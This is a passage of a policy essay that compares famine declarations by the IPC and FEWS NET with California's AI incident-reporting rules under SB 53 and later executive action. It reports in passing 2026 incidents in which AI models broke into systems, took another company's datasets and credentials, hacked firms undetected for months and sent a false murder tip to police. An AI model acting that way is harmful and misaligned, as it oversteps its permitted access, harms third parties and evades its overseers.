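The UN declared famine in Bay but not in Juba. In July, the chance that Bay's death rate had reached the famine level was close to zero, so the UN would not have declared famine there any sooner even if it had required only a 10% probability. A lower standard of proof allows an earlier declaration only when the evidence is uncertain, and it does not help when the threshold measures a late stage of the harm.

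The 59% figure depends on a guess about how people react, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood. The guess may be too pessimistic. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing on public warnings, writes that after a single false alarm, people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the false alarm happened. Repeated false alarms are more dangerous. Famine donors are a small group of governments with staff who can read the analysis, so an explanation should reach them more easily than it reaches the public.

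The harm from missing a famine also depends on how much a declaration would change. If donors already responded fully to Phase 4, fewer people would die because of a missed famine finding, and the Famine Review Committee could be strict with less risk. The reforms that Roy and Farr want would therefore also make Russo's caution safer. While donors wait for the word "famine", each week of caution does more harm, but the Feinstein International Center argues against lowering the threshold because calling every emergency a famine would leave donors unable to tell which places need scarce money most.

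### AI deadlines that start at discovery

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, so the deadline limits only delays after discovery. Anthropic did not discover the January 2026 break-in by one of its models until August. Even if the law had required a report, one filed on time could have arrived more than seven months after the break-in. Most of the time lost after the false tip to Philadelphia's police also passed before the tip was discovered.

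If a reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers harm, it never starts for a company that does not search its logs. FSNAU surveyed Somali households on a seasonal schedule, whether or not anyone had raised an alarm. Developers could also search their records on a schedule, which would put some limit on the delay between a harm and its discovery.

Fifteen days is also far too long for harms that spread within hours. An AI-driven worm that doubled the number of infected computers every three hours would go from one machine to 256 in a day and more than 16 million in three days, if it did not run out of targets. A report on day 15 would help investigators but would come too late to help stop the spread. California's 24-hour rule might not apply, because it requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

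Slow harms have the opposite problem, because they may have no clear date of discovery. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example used to send home 50 seriously ill patients a year by mistake, and its AI system raises this to 60. Each case looks like an ordinary error. The yearly number would vary by about seven by chance, so ten extra cases in the first year would prove little. The hospital would need about two years of data to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and by then the system would have sent home 20 extra patients.

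Ten similar hospitals that pooled their records could reach the same standard in about ten weeks, though just as many patients would have been harmed by then. The developer may be the only party able to see the pattern across all of them. Like Checchi and Robinson, anyone looking for it would need to know how many errors to expect without the system, so the hospitals would have to start counting errors before they installed it.

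### When to publish before there is proof

In a provisional finding, the declaring body states that a case has probably crossed a threshold, explains what is still unknown and sets a date for confirming or withdrawing the finding. This makes most sense when the harm is growing faster than the evidence, as often happens with hunger. Hillier and Dempsey note that malnutrition and deaths rise ever more steeply as a crisis develops, so waiting a month near the threshold leads to more deaths than waiting a month earlier on.

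The bar for a provisional finding should depend on the actions it triggers. Asking a developer to preserve its logs, or warning other companies to check their systems, takes little effort and is easy to reverse. If a false provisional finding does a tenth as much harm as a false declaration, and a miss still does nine times as much harm as a false declaration, the bar falls from 10% to about 1%. Fines or the forced withdrawal of a product would need much stronger evidence. In the hospital's case, it might be sensible to have a doctor check each patient the system marks for discharge, starting well before the two years are up.

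With a bar of 1%, nearly all the weakest alerts would be false, and Russo's objection would apply again. An authority could reduce the damage by sending such alerts only to the security teams or hospitals that can check them, and by publicly explaining any false alarm that people had already heard about.

A provisional finding is also useful when whoever holds the missing evidence benefits from delay. OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings on the Medicare breach with Australia's government. Hugging Face published a warning five days before OpenAI came forward, without waiting to learn who was responsible.

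## Political pressure on those who classify

A government or company that expects an unwelcome finding can try to keep investigators out, dispute and replace their data, redefine the threshold, block publication, or cut off funding. Famine analysts have faced most of these tactics. The best-documented case in AI concerns a definition. California's SB 53 lost several of its stricter provisions shortly before it passed. Lobbying a legislature is legal and ordinary, unlike threatening an analyst, but a company that persuades lawmakers to drop a kind of incident from the reporting list doesn't need to suppress reports about it.

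### Tigray: publishing without the government's consent

In June 2021 the IPC analysed hunger in Tigray, where Ethiopia's army was fighting regional forces, and found more than 350,000 people in Phase 5. The central government challenged the method and the conclusions. The IPC published anyway, with a disclaimer that the government had not endorsed the report.

A senior official later told Reuters that the government "perceived the publication as unilateral and unauthorized". Ethiopia expelled seven senior UN officials, whom it accused of meddling in its affairs, and blocked the IPC from further work in the country. When Masri and colleagues reported in December 2024, the IPC had still done no new analysis there, although the official said talks to repair relations had begun.

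The disclaimer worked in the short run. Donors got a number in the middle of a war, and readers could see that the government disputed it. But publishing the report also led to more than three years without an IPC analysis in a country of over 100 million people. Largely because of this dispute, outsiders had no classification to check against when Tigray's regional administration declared a famine in December 2023. The IPC might have kept its access by withholding the report, but only until it published something else the government disliked.

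### Zamzam: rejecting the survey and arguing about the border

Sudanese officials rejected MSF's finding that almost 25% of the 659 children it measured in Zamzam were malnourished. In August 2024 Ibrahim Khatir, the head of North Darfur's health ministry, told Reuters that aid groups used such figures "as advertising" to raise money for houses, cars and salaries. MSF called its findings "unambiguous".

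Officials also objected to the consequences of a famine finding. In June 2024 Sudan's ambassador to the UN criticised "a narrative whereby famine can be dictated from above". A declaration would have increased pressure on the government to open a border crossing from Chad that aid agencies needed. The ambassador called the crossing a "Pandora's box" through which weapons would reach the Rapid Support Forces. The agriculture minister, Abubakr al-Bushra, made similar points in a letter to Jose Lopez, who runs the IPC's global programme. Lopez answered on 4 July that the diversion of aid and the spread of the war "go beyond the purpose and objectives of a Famine Review".

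The worry about weapons may have been sincere, since weapons can cross an open border along with food. That is a reason to inspect trucks, but it has no bearing on how many children are malnourished. Lopez could refuse the minister without accusing him of lying, because the purpose of a review was already settled.

Reuters examined satellite images of seven graveyards in the camp and found an average of at least 1.6 new graves a day in March 2024 and at least four a day by November. Even at March's rate, about 290 graves would have been dug in the six months between MSF's publication and the IPC's famine announcement. The images probably miss many burials, especially of small children.

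It is hard to establish how much of the delay the government caused, because fighting and a telecommunications blackout also slowed data collection, and MSF's survey covered only two of the three famine indicators. Still, when a government rejects the best survey available, analysts have to prove more, which takes longer.

### Yemen: pressure to find more hunger

The Houthis, the rebels who control northern Yemen, allegedly wanted the opposite result. Sources at the World Food Programme (WFP) told Masri and colleagues that the Houthis' humanitarian agency handpicked the people who surveyed households in 2023. A member of the IPC's working group said that Houthi officials then pressed the group to classify many urban areas as food emergencies, even though people there had food and working markets. The member said the officials threatened analysts with consequences if they refused.

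The Houthi agency called these allegations "false and untrue". It said that the WFP had chosen half the data collectors, that the collection met standards agreed with the WFP, and that nobody had pressured the group. It also called Yemen's humanitarian crisis an "undisputed fact", which may well be true but doesn't rule out inflated figures.

According to three IPC sources, a global team checked the data and found that it overstated hunger. The IPC then declined to publish the Houthi-led analysis. It also withheld its own evaluation because it feared for people's safety. Houthi forces have detained dozens of UN and charity workers, and the Houthi agency describes these arrests as lawful.

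The accusers are anonymous, understandably given the arrests. The refusal to publish supports their account, but outsiders cannot check the IPC's reasons for refusing. The Houthis did not get the classification they allegedly wanted, but people in northern Yemen were still left without an accurate one.

An authority is likely to exaggerate hunger if it can control or divert the resulting aid, and to deny hunger if the aid would help people on the other side of a war. The target in Yemen was a Phase 4 classification, which does not require meeting the three-part famine test, so an authority could justify it with much less false evidence.

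### Compromises before publication

Some political pressure involves no letter or threat that reporters could find. Daniel Maxwell and Peter Hailey, two members of the Famine Review Committee, write in ENN's *Evidence, Analysis, and the Politics of Declaring Famine* that when the data are weak and powerful people already have a preferred story, analysts often settle on a "Goldilocks" compromise. It rests partly on the evidence and partly on "perceptions of what political actors will allow analysts to say". Some governments, donors and agencies even specify what a report may and may not contain.

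Maxwell and Hailey studied the politics of famine analysis for two years and drew on more than a dozen analyses. They do not name the compromised reports, so readers cannot tell which past classifications to distrust. Their account does suggest that the public quarrels in Ethiopia and Sudan are a minority of cases, since a government has no reason to reject a finding that an analyst has already softened.

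### FEWS NET and its single funder

On 23 December 2024, FEWS NET, which the US government funds, warned that famine was unfolding in the far north of Gaza. The next day Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the alert irresponsible. He said it assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people remained in the area when the true figure was 7,000 to 15,000. FEWS NET withdrew the alert within days, and US officials told the Associated Press that the government's aid agency, USAID, had asked it to. USAID said it had noticed discrepancies in the population estimates before publication.

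If Lew was right, FEWS NET's population figure was between four and eleven times too high. That would be a serious error, but it would not necessarily make the warning wrong. The famine threshold is 14 deaths a day for 70,000 people but only two for 10,000, so a given number of deaths would be stronger evidence of famine in the smaller population. But the same deliveries would also provide more food per person. At the bottom of Lew's range, the area would have fewer than the 10,000 people the IPC requires for a classification.

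A technical objection can be correct and still come from someone with a political interest. The United States funded the alert and was also Israel's main arms supplier. FEWS NET took the alert down, which left readers with only Ambassador Lew's side. It could have kept the alert up with a correction and a reply to him, so that readers could judge the dispute for themselves.

A month later, the new Trump administration froze foreign aid and FEWS NET went offline. The freeze covered almost every kind of aid, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to silence famine warnings specifically. The network later reopened, but not for every country. *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (Bouscaren, 2026) reports that the network stopped posting data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, then said it would resume in September 2026. At the time, drought had raised fears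 of famine in Somalia.

A funder can therefore stop the next finding without disputing the last one, or even caring about it. The IPC carried on in 2025 because several governments pay for it, but it lost a partner whose analyses it uses. That partner had produced one of the two analyses of Zamzam that went to the Famine Review Committee.

### What SB 53 lost before it passed

SB 53 was the second attempt at a California law on the most advanced models. State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut down a dangerous model. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, and 165 companies and organisations registered opposition.

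Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Governor Newsom appointed an expert group that recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener drafted SB 53 to match. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to require annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

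Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 over the summer of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators dated 11 September, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and adds some details.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
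| Theft or alteration of model weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable only if death or injury results |
| Casualties needed for a "catastrophic risk" | 100 | More than 50 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees in certain safety roles only |
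| Risk assessments for models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

Lawmakers made the law stricter in one respect by halving its figure of 100 casualties. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had earlier asked Wiener in a hearing where the figure came from and told him it seemed like a lot. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said of choosing a figure, "We had to pick a number."

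The lower fine also applies to a developer that fails to report an incident. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

### Who asked for the changes

The committee attributed the cuts to opponents of the bill without saying which opponent had asked for which cut. Mebust told the Public Press that the final changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The AI company Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association. When the newspaper asked about individual edits, Wiener could not recall many details and a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

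More than 50 organisations registered support for the bill. Nine opposed it, four of them unless lawmakers amended it further. Three of those four, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote a joint letter after the September changes. They welcomed "meaningful improvements" but asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, a more flexible deadline for incident reports because a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and better protection for trade secrets. They also argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, so the law should be based on the model rather than the developer's revenue.

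In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that duplicate rules would slow American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them, and that a state could not run tests that needed sensitive national security information. The law lets the state accept federal rules or guidance that are at least as strict, but a company cannot comply with the law by signing the EU's Code.

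Anthropic supported the final bill. It preferred required disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047, and warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure work. Newsom said at the signing that the law balanced protecting communities with letting the industry thrive, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

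Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes enforcement without audits as more "trust" than "verify". Discussing stolen weights, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called such a theft a "huge, huge red flag" because it makes later injuries possible.

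The critics have the better case against limiting reports to actual harm, because a state that learns of a theft only after the thief has hurt someone can no longer prevent the injury. The limit does have one advantage. A developer can hardly dispute whether someone died, but has much more room to argue about whether an incident "could lead to safety risks."

But the cuts probably did not determine how California treated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents took another company's datasets and credentials, and nothing published suggests that anyone stole OpenAI's weights. The audits would not have started until 2030. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because the bill offered the state several ways to act. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna said that federal regulation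 would be better.

The wording agreed in Sacramento also reached other states. In September 2025, New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's signature, covered events that showed an increased risk of serious harm even if nobody had yet been harmed. The final version uses California's definition, as does the law in Illinois. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane) approvingly describes this convergence as "reverse federalism", in which states agree on a common framework before Washington does. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer one definition to three. Convergence also means that a few days of negotiation in one capital can settle what developers must report in all three states.

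### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major AI lab to do so. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, and said it aimed to raise standards across the industry.

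The phrase "could bypass" would cover dangerous conduct before anyone suffered harm, which improves on the signed law. The rest of the proposal closely fits OpenAI's incident. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police, since sending a tip bypasses no security controls. It also would not cover a model that deceived its own developer but touched nobody else's systems.

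OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the cost of staff and monitoring could become a "moat" protecting established companies from newcomers. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Lehane made a similar point in 2025, when he asked California to exempt small developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear.

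Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary. How much the new duties shielded established developers from competition would depend on whom they covered. If they applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, most newcomers would be exempt. But as in Yemen, a party may want a danger rated higher or lower, and a certifier needs protection from pressure in either direction.

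### Newsom's order of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). His stated reasons included apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had hacked companies, in some cases "undetected for months". He also cited calls from within the industry for stricter regulation, and Congress's inaction.

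He gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on four changes:

- placing independent verification organisations inside the largest developers' labs to carry out audits;
- having such organisations check developers' safety plans and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that companies had recently disclosed.

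The order did not itself change what a developer has to report. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that it revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years before. Supporters of the bill call the veto a mistake, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing it would have put state policy about two years ahead. Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53 and that its authors designed it to be updated as threats changed.

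This defence is partly fair. Newsom asked for evidence in 2024 and acted in 2026, when there was some. But waiting for evidence before requiring incident reports is a problem, because those reports are one of the main ways a state gets evidence. California learned of the Hugging Face attack because two companies chose to speak publicly.

The agencies' advice, released on 18 November, included wider incident reporting and continuing outside oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare for draft bills that lawmakers had based on the advice. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the decision on a special session would probably fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra.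 Becerra has promised "full incident reporting" and independent verification. The 2025 definition remains in force until the legislature acts.

### Access, publication and money in AI

AI companies control access and data more completely than most governments do in a famine. OpenAI limited what the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine. The logs were on OpenAI's systems, so no other organisation could have collected its own data, as MSF did when it surveyed Zamzam.

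Companies also have some legal control over publication. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish. They must explain each removal and keep the full text for five years, but according to the Public Press, the law gives the state no power to inspect what they removed. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which could show how many incidents companies have reported but will not name the developers.

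Officials face a different kind of financial pressure than in famine work. No developer funds the Office of Emergency Services the way Washington funds FEWS NET. But Lehane's letter began by reminding Newsom that AI companies added "billions of dollars of revenue" to the state budget, and it warned against driving start-ups away. The Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, has estimated that the industry could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030.

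Meta set up a political fund to resist regulation, while employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Wiener's campaign for Congress. Legislators hear from companies on several sides, which is better than hearing from only one, but almost all of the money comes from people with a stake in AI.

### Which protections worked

The IPC protected its analysts best in Gaza. In November 2023 a convoy carrying MSF staff and their families came under fire there, and two people died. MSF said the evidence pointed to a deliberate Israeli attack, and Israel's military did not answer Reuters' questions about it. The IPC began its analysis a few weeks later by video call, with the analysts' cameras off. A facilitator hid each analyst's identity before admitting them, so they appeared only as "Analyst 1", "Analyst 2" and so on. The group finished its work, and in March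 2024 the IPC warned that famine was imminent in northern Gaza.

Anonymity did not protect the people collecting data on the ground. In Yemen, the IPC could perhaps have published its evaluation without names, but the Houthis could still have punished its local staff. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking whether an analyst has a conflict of interest, so it is safest when the reasons for a finding are public.

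SB 53 offers a weaker form of the same protection. Large developers must give employees who handle critical safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and must provide monthly updates on what the company has done about them. The 2025 amendments removed protection for contractors, and the committee noted that this leaves out external auditors and people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses. Outside testers were the first to disclose some of the incidents of 2026, so the law fails to protect people whose information would be valuable.

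Publishing reasons has had mixed results. In Sudan, a written purpose for famine reviews gave Lopez grounds to turn down a minister. In California, the committee's list of cuts did not prevent any of them, but it let critics show a year later what lawmakers had given up. The list would have been more useful if it had named who asked for each cut, since a company may think harder about requesting an amendment it has to defend in public.

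Having several funders probably mattered most in Zamzam. MSF lives mainly on private donations, the US government paid for FEWS NET, and a group of Western governments paid for the IPC. Sudan's government could reject the survey but could not cut off funding to anyone who relied on it. This protection weakens when the funders share an interest, as Western governments sometimes do. It also works less well for AI, because even an investigator with ample independent funding needs the developer's permission to read the logs.

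## Deciding when the data are missing

In November 2020 the Famine Review Committee concluded that famine was probably under way in the west of Pibor County, South Sudan, where about three-quarters of the county's people lived. It left the east "unclassified" because essential evidence was missing. The committee had not found that conditions there were below the famine thresholds, and it warned that two of the four eastern districts were at risk of famine.

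When a review does not confirm a famine outright, it may find that the thresholds were not crossed, that they probably were, or that nobody can tell. People easily confuse "not crossed" with "nobody can tell" because neither finding marks the area as a famine on the map.

### How the IPC grades evidence

The IPC scores evidence on whether it describes current conditions and how sound the method was. Reliable evidence scores R2, somewhat reliable evidence R1, and anything weaker R0. In the examples in the IPC's manual, a recent food survey of more than 25 randomly chosen clusters (such as villages) scores R2, an aid worker's report from a two-day field trip scores R1, and workshop participants' memories of dry fields they saw on holiday two months earlier score R0.

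The famine guidance attached to the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Pibor County* (2020) sets the minimum for each finding.

| Finding | Evidence normally needed | Where aid workers have little or no access |
|---|---|---|
| Famine | R2 on food, malnutrition and deaths, plus four other pieces of at least R1 | R0 on all three, plus two other pieces of R1 |
| Famine likely | R1 on two of the three, plus four other pieces of at least R1 | R0 on two of the three, plus two other pieces of R1 |

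If analysts have reliable figures for malnutrition and deaths but not for food, they can infer the lack of food from other evidence. In Baidoa, Somalia, for example, a day's wage bought 75% less sorghum in June 2011 than a year earlier. The committee can also give its opinion when the evidence falls short of the minimum for "famine likely".

Under the guidance, both labels are meant to describe equally severe conditions and differ only in how good the evidence is. The IPC has since renamed them, and its factsheet (IPC, 2025) calls a confirmed famine "famine with solid evidence". "Famine with reasonable evidence" means that two of the three thresholds have clearly been reached and analysts judge that the third probably has.

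Maxwell and Hailey wrote in ENN that these tools protect strongly against false declarations of famine but only weakly against missing a real one. They also objected to maps that extend findings from accessible areas to places nobody could visit, where conditions may well be worse, and would mark those places "inaccessible" instead. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), a study of 10,000 IPC assessments from 2017 to 2023, found that the system tends to understate how widespread and severe crises are. The study covers hunger in general, so it does not show how many famines the IPC has missed, but underestimation is the kind of error that worried Maxwell and Hailey.

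### "Famine likely" in South Sudan

The evidence from western Pibor was strongest on food. A third of households had Household Hunger Scale scores indicating catastrophe. The committee checked these against other answers and removed doubtful cases, which left 23% of households, still above the 20% threshold.

The malnutrition data were arm measurements from a vaccination campaign, which put the rate at 21.4%. In three earlier surveys in Pibor, weighing and measuring children gave rates 7 to 15 percentage points higher than arm measurements did, and ten points higher on average. Adding ten points brings the rate to 31.4%, just over the famine level of 30%, but adding seven brings it to only 28.4%. The adjustment was therefore reasonable, but it left some doubt about whether malnutrition had reached the famine level.

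Nobody had surveyed deaths, and floodwater made it impossible to count graves. Media reports, citing local officials, said 13 people had died of hunger in Pibor and 37 in Maruwa Hills, but the committee could not calculate a death rate from these numbers. It judged that deaths among young children had plausibly passed the famine level.

South Sudan's government rejected the finding. It said 11,000 people in the country faced starvation, while the food security experts counted 105,000 in six counties, according to Devex's *In South Sudan, the politicization of famine may hinder a response*. Two aid organisations told Devex they had decided not to publicise the announcement because they feared retaliation. One approached donors privately instead.

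Luca Russo of FAO later told Devex that the "famine likely" label had caused confusion and that donors had been slow to respond. The label may partly explain the slow response, but donors were also hearing a denial from the government and very little from aid groups. The new name, "famine with reasonable evidence", comes close to what Russo wanted because it puts the famine first and the doubt second. The World Peace Foundation now lists Pibor under that name. The drawback is that headlines will often shorten it to "famine".

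### How far a survey can miss

Better access would not remove all doubt. Suppose interviewers ask about 3,000 people and record every death among them over 90 days. At exactly the famine rate, they should expect

3,000 × 90 × 2/10,000 = 54 deaths.

The number of deaths varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of 54, or 7.3. About 95% of such surveys would find between 40 and 68 deaths, or roughly 1.5 to 2.5 per 10,000 people a day. In an area exactly at the threshold, about half of surveys would give a rate below it.

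Survey teams usually visit several households in each of a few dozen villages, because travelling to thousands of scattered homes would take too long. Neighbours share wells, diseases and attacks, so each extra household in a village adds less information than one elsewhere. According to the IPC manual, this clustering often multiplies the variance by 1.5 to 2.5. The range then widens to about 1.35–2.65 with a multiplier of 1.5, and to about 1.2–2.8 with a multiplier of 2.5.

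The IPC's minimum sample for a cluster survey of deaths is 645 households, a size chosen to estimate the death rate to within 0.6 deaths per 10,000 people per day. To narrow the range to between 1.9 and 2.1, interviewers would have to ask about some 85,000 people, even with a simple random sample. That is about a sixth of Zamzam's population in 2024.

A larger sample does not correct every error. If everyone in a household has died, nobody is left to answer. People who have fled may not know when their relatives died, or whether hunger or violence killed them.

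### Northern Gaza in April 2024

In March 2024 the committee projected that famine would begin in northern Gaza by the end of May. FEWS NET analysed conditions in April and concluded that famine was already under way, with reasonable evidence. It had no staff in Gaza and no food survey from that month, so it estimated how much food had arrived and used that to estimate malnutrition and deaths.

FEWS NET calculated that humanitarian food covered 59% to 63% of people's calorie needs in April, up from 9% in February. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Review of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) IPC-Compatible Analysis* (2024) objected that this left out commercial and privately contracted deliveries, as well as flour and other supplies for bakeries. With commercial and private deliveries included, the committee estimated 75% to 109%, or 157% if those deliveries were at the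 top of their possible range. It agreed that the poorest people might not have been able to afford or reach this food, but thought at least some of it was probably accessible.

The committee therefore did not find FEWS NET's analysis plausible. It also said it was "unable to make a determination" on whether northern Gaza had passed the famine thresholds, because up-to-date data were lacking. FEWS NET's *Gaza Strip Targeted Analysis (May 31, 2024)* kept the weaker claim that famine was possibly ongoing.

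Two weeks later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a brief on the review titled *Expert Panel Rejects Claims of Famine in Northern Gaza* (2024). The title was only partly accurate, because the committee had rejected an analysis without ruling out a famine.

Later that June, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) issued a further report using newer data. It accepted a Phase 4 classification for 1 May to 15 June and said the evidence did not indicate that famine was occurring. This was much closer to "not crossed", but it did not settle what had happened in April.

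### The August 2025 classification

On 22 August 2025 the committee classified Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, as in famine with reasonable evidence. Nobody had been able to survey a random sample of households. Aid organisations had planned such a survey during the ceasefire that began in January, but fighting resumed in March before they could carry it out.

The committee's malnutrition figures came from arm measurements, because Israeli bombing had destroyed many clinics along with their scales and height boards, as Masri and colleagues reported. A health worker puts a tape around the middle of a child's upper arm, and a child under five counts as acutely malnourished if the reading is below 125 millimetres. The measurement is quick, and the IPC says it is strongly related to the risk of death. But according to the manual, the overlap between the children it identifies and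 those identified by weight for height is around 40–50%.

The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, repeated a Washington Free Beacon report that the IPC had lowered its malnutrition threshold for Gaza from 30% to 15%. The IPC replied, correctly, that the 15% level applies to arm measurements, which it had accepted for famine classifications since 2019 and had used in South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024. However, the IPC's manual requires analysts to interpret arm measurements in light of local conditions, and a rate above 15% can mean Phase 4 or Phase 5 on the malnutrition scale.

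Israel made more substantial objections in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), which COGAT, the Israeli body that oversees aid to Gaza, wrote with the foreign ministry. *Politics Disguised as Science* argued that in the Middle East, weight for height finds only about 1.3 times as many malnourished children as arm measurements do, not 1.9 times as the IPC claimed. Dividing the 30% weight-for-height threshold by 1.3 gives an arm measurement cut-off of about 23%, while dividing by 1.9 gives about 16%.

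The IPC Famine Review Committee responded on 19 December 2025 in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses*. It defended the 1.9 ratio, which it had based on the median rates in nine regional surveys because it had no suitable survey from Gaza, but acknowledged that other methods could give different results. In Pibor, the committee's own ten-point adjustment implied a cut-off of about 20%. A fixed 15% is therefore a convenient default rather than an exact equivalent of 30%.

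COGAT also argued that the rate in the July data did not reach even 15%. The full set covered more than 15,700 children and gave a rate of 12.2%. With so many children, random sampling error would be only about half a percentage point, so the dispute is about which children health workers measured and when.

The committee said it had divided the data into half-months because conditions were changing quickly. If malnutrition rose during July, the average for the whole month would be lower than the rate at the end. COGAT answered that the tables in the committee's report showed no such rise. According to COGAT, the IPC acknowledged on 30 August that its analysis had relied on a different dataset, received on 12 August and missing from the report. The committee says differences between versions of the data were minor and changed no classification. COGAT is still right to criticise the omission,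 because readers could not check the figures that mattered most.

COGAT objected that many of the children in the sample came from hospitals and feeding programmes, where sick children are more common. The committee accepted that this could raise the rate but said other biases lowered it more. Many of the screened children had been receiving extra food, and screening programmes look for new cases, so they leave out children already in treatment. Suppose 8 of every 100 children are in treatment for malnutrition, and screening finds 12 malnourished children among the other 92. The screening rate is 13%, but the true rate is 20%. The committee's argument is plausible, but only a random survey could show which effect was larger.

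COGAT said that two food surveys in July had found 36% and 12% of households in the worst category, on either side of the 20% threshold, and that the committee had relied mainly on the higher figure. It also said that a famine should have caused 100 to 200 deaths a day, while figures from Gaza's health ministry were almost a hundred times lower than the death threshold. If the ministry counted only deaths that doctors attributed to malnutrition, its figures would leave out many that the threshold includes, such as deaths from disease among weakened people. Deaths are still the weakest part of the committee's case, because the gap to explain is very large and the committee's December statement does not discuss them.

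COGAT also accused some committee members of openly supporting attacks on Israel. Such views would be a reason to check the committee's work carefully, but they would not make a malnutrition rate wrong. COGAT itself spoke for one side in the war, and that side controlled much of the access that a proper survey needed. The committee says that in four of its five Gaza reviews over two years, the same 15% cut-off did not lead it to classify malnutrition as Phase 5. Together with its refusal to endorse FEWS NET's finding in 2024, this makes it hard to believe that the committee was determined to find famine.

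In December the committee reaffirmed that famine conditions had existed from July to mid-August. The published evidence supports saying that the threshold was probably, but not certainly, crossed.

The committee also described a cycle in Gaza in which supplies increased after warnings, then new restrictions followed and malnutrition rose again. It wanted a projection to count as effective if the response to it prevented the famine. This standard is reasonable, but people could use it to excuse any failed forecast. Analysts can reduce this problem by stating in advance how much extra aid would prevent the projected famine.

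### Counting graves from space

In Zamzam, the Famine Review Committee used Reuters' count of new graves as one substitute for missing death records. The journalists had compared high-resolution optical and radar satellite images taken on different dates.

The grave count cannot show how people died or whether the death rate had reached the famine level, which is 100 deaths a day for a camp of Zamzam's size. In February 2024, MSF estimated that one child was dying every two hours, or 12 a day. If that was still true in March, when Reuters counted about 1.6 new graves a day, the count included fewer than one in seven child deaths, even if every new grave was a child's.

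Grave counts are better at showing change. By November the figure was about four a day. If the share of burials visible from above stayed about the same, deaths had risen to roughly two and a half times the March level. But the count could also have risen for another reason, such as families changing cemeteries. Haan told Reuters that the IPC was working with Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab on ways to use similar analyses.

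### Fewer surveys in 2026

Substitutes are becoming more important because there are fewer surveys. *When crises disappear from view* (International Food Policy Research Institute, October 2026) reports that funding cuts and declining survey coverage have left major gaps in the data, including in Somalia and Nigeria. If analysts stop surveying the worst districts, the reported number of hungry people can fall while hunger is getting worse.

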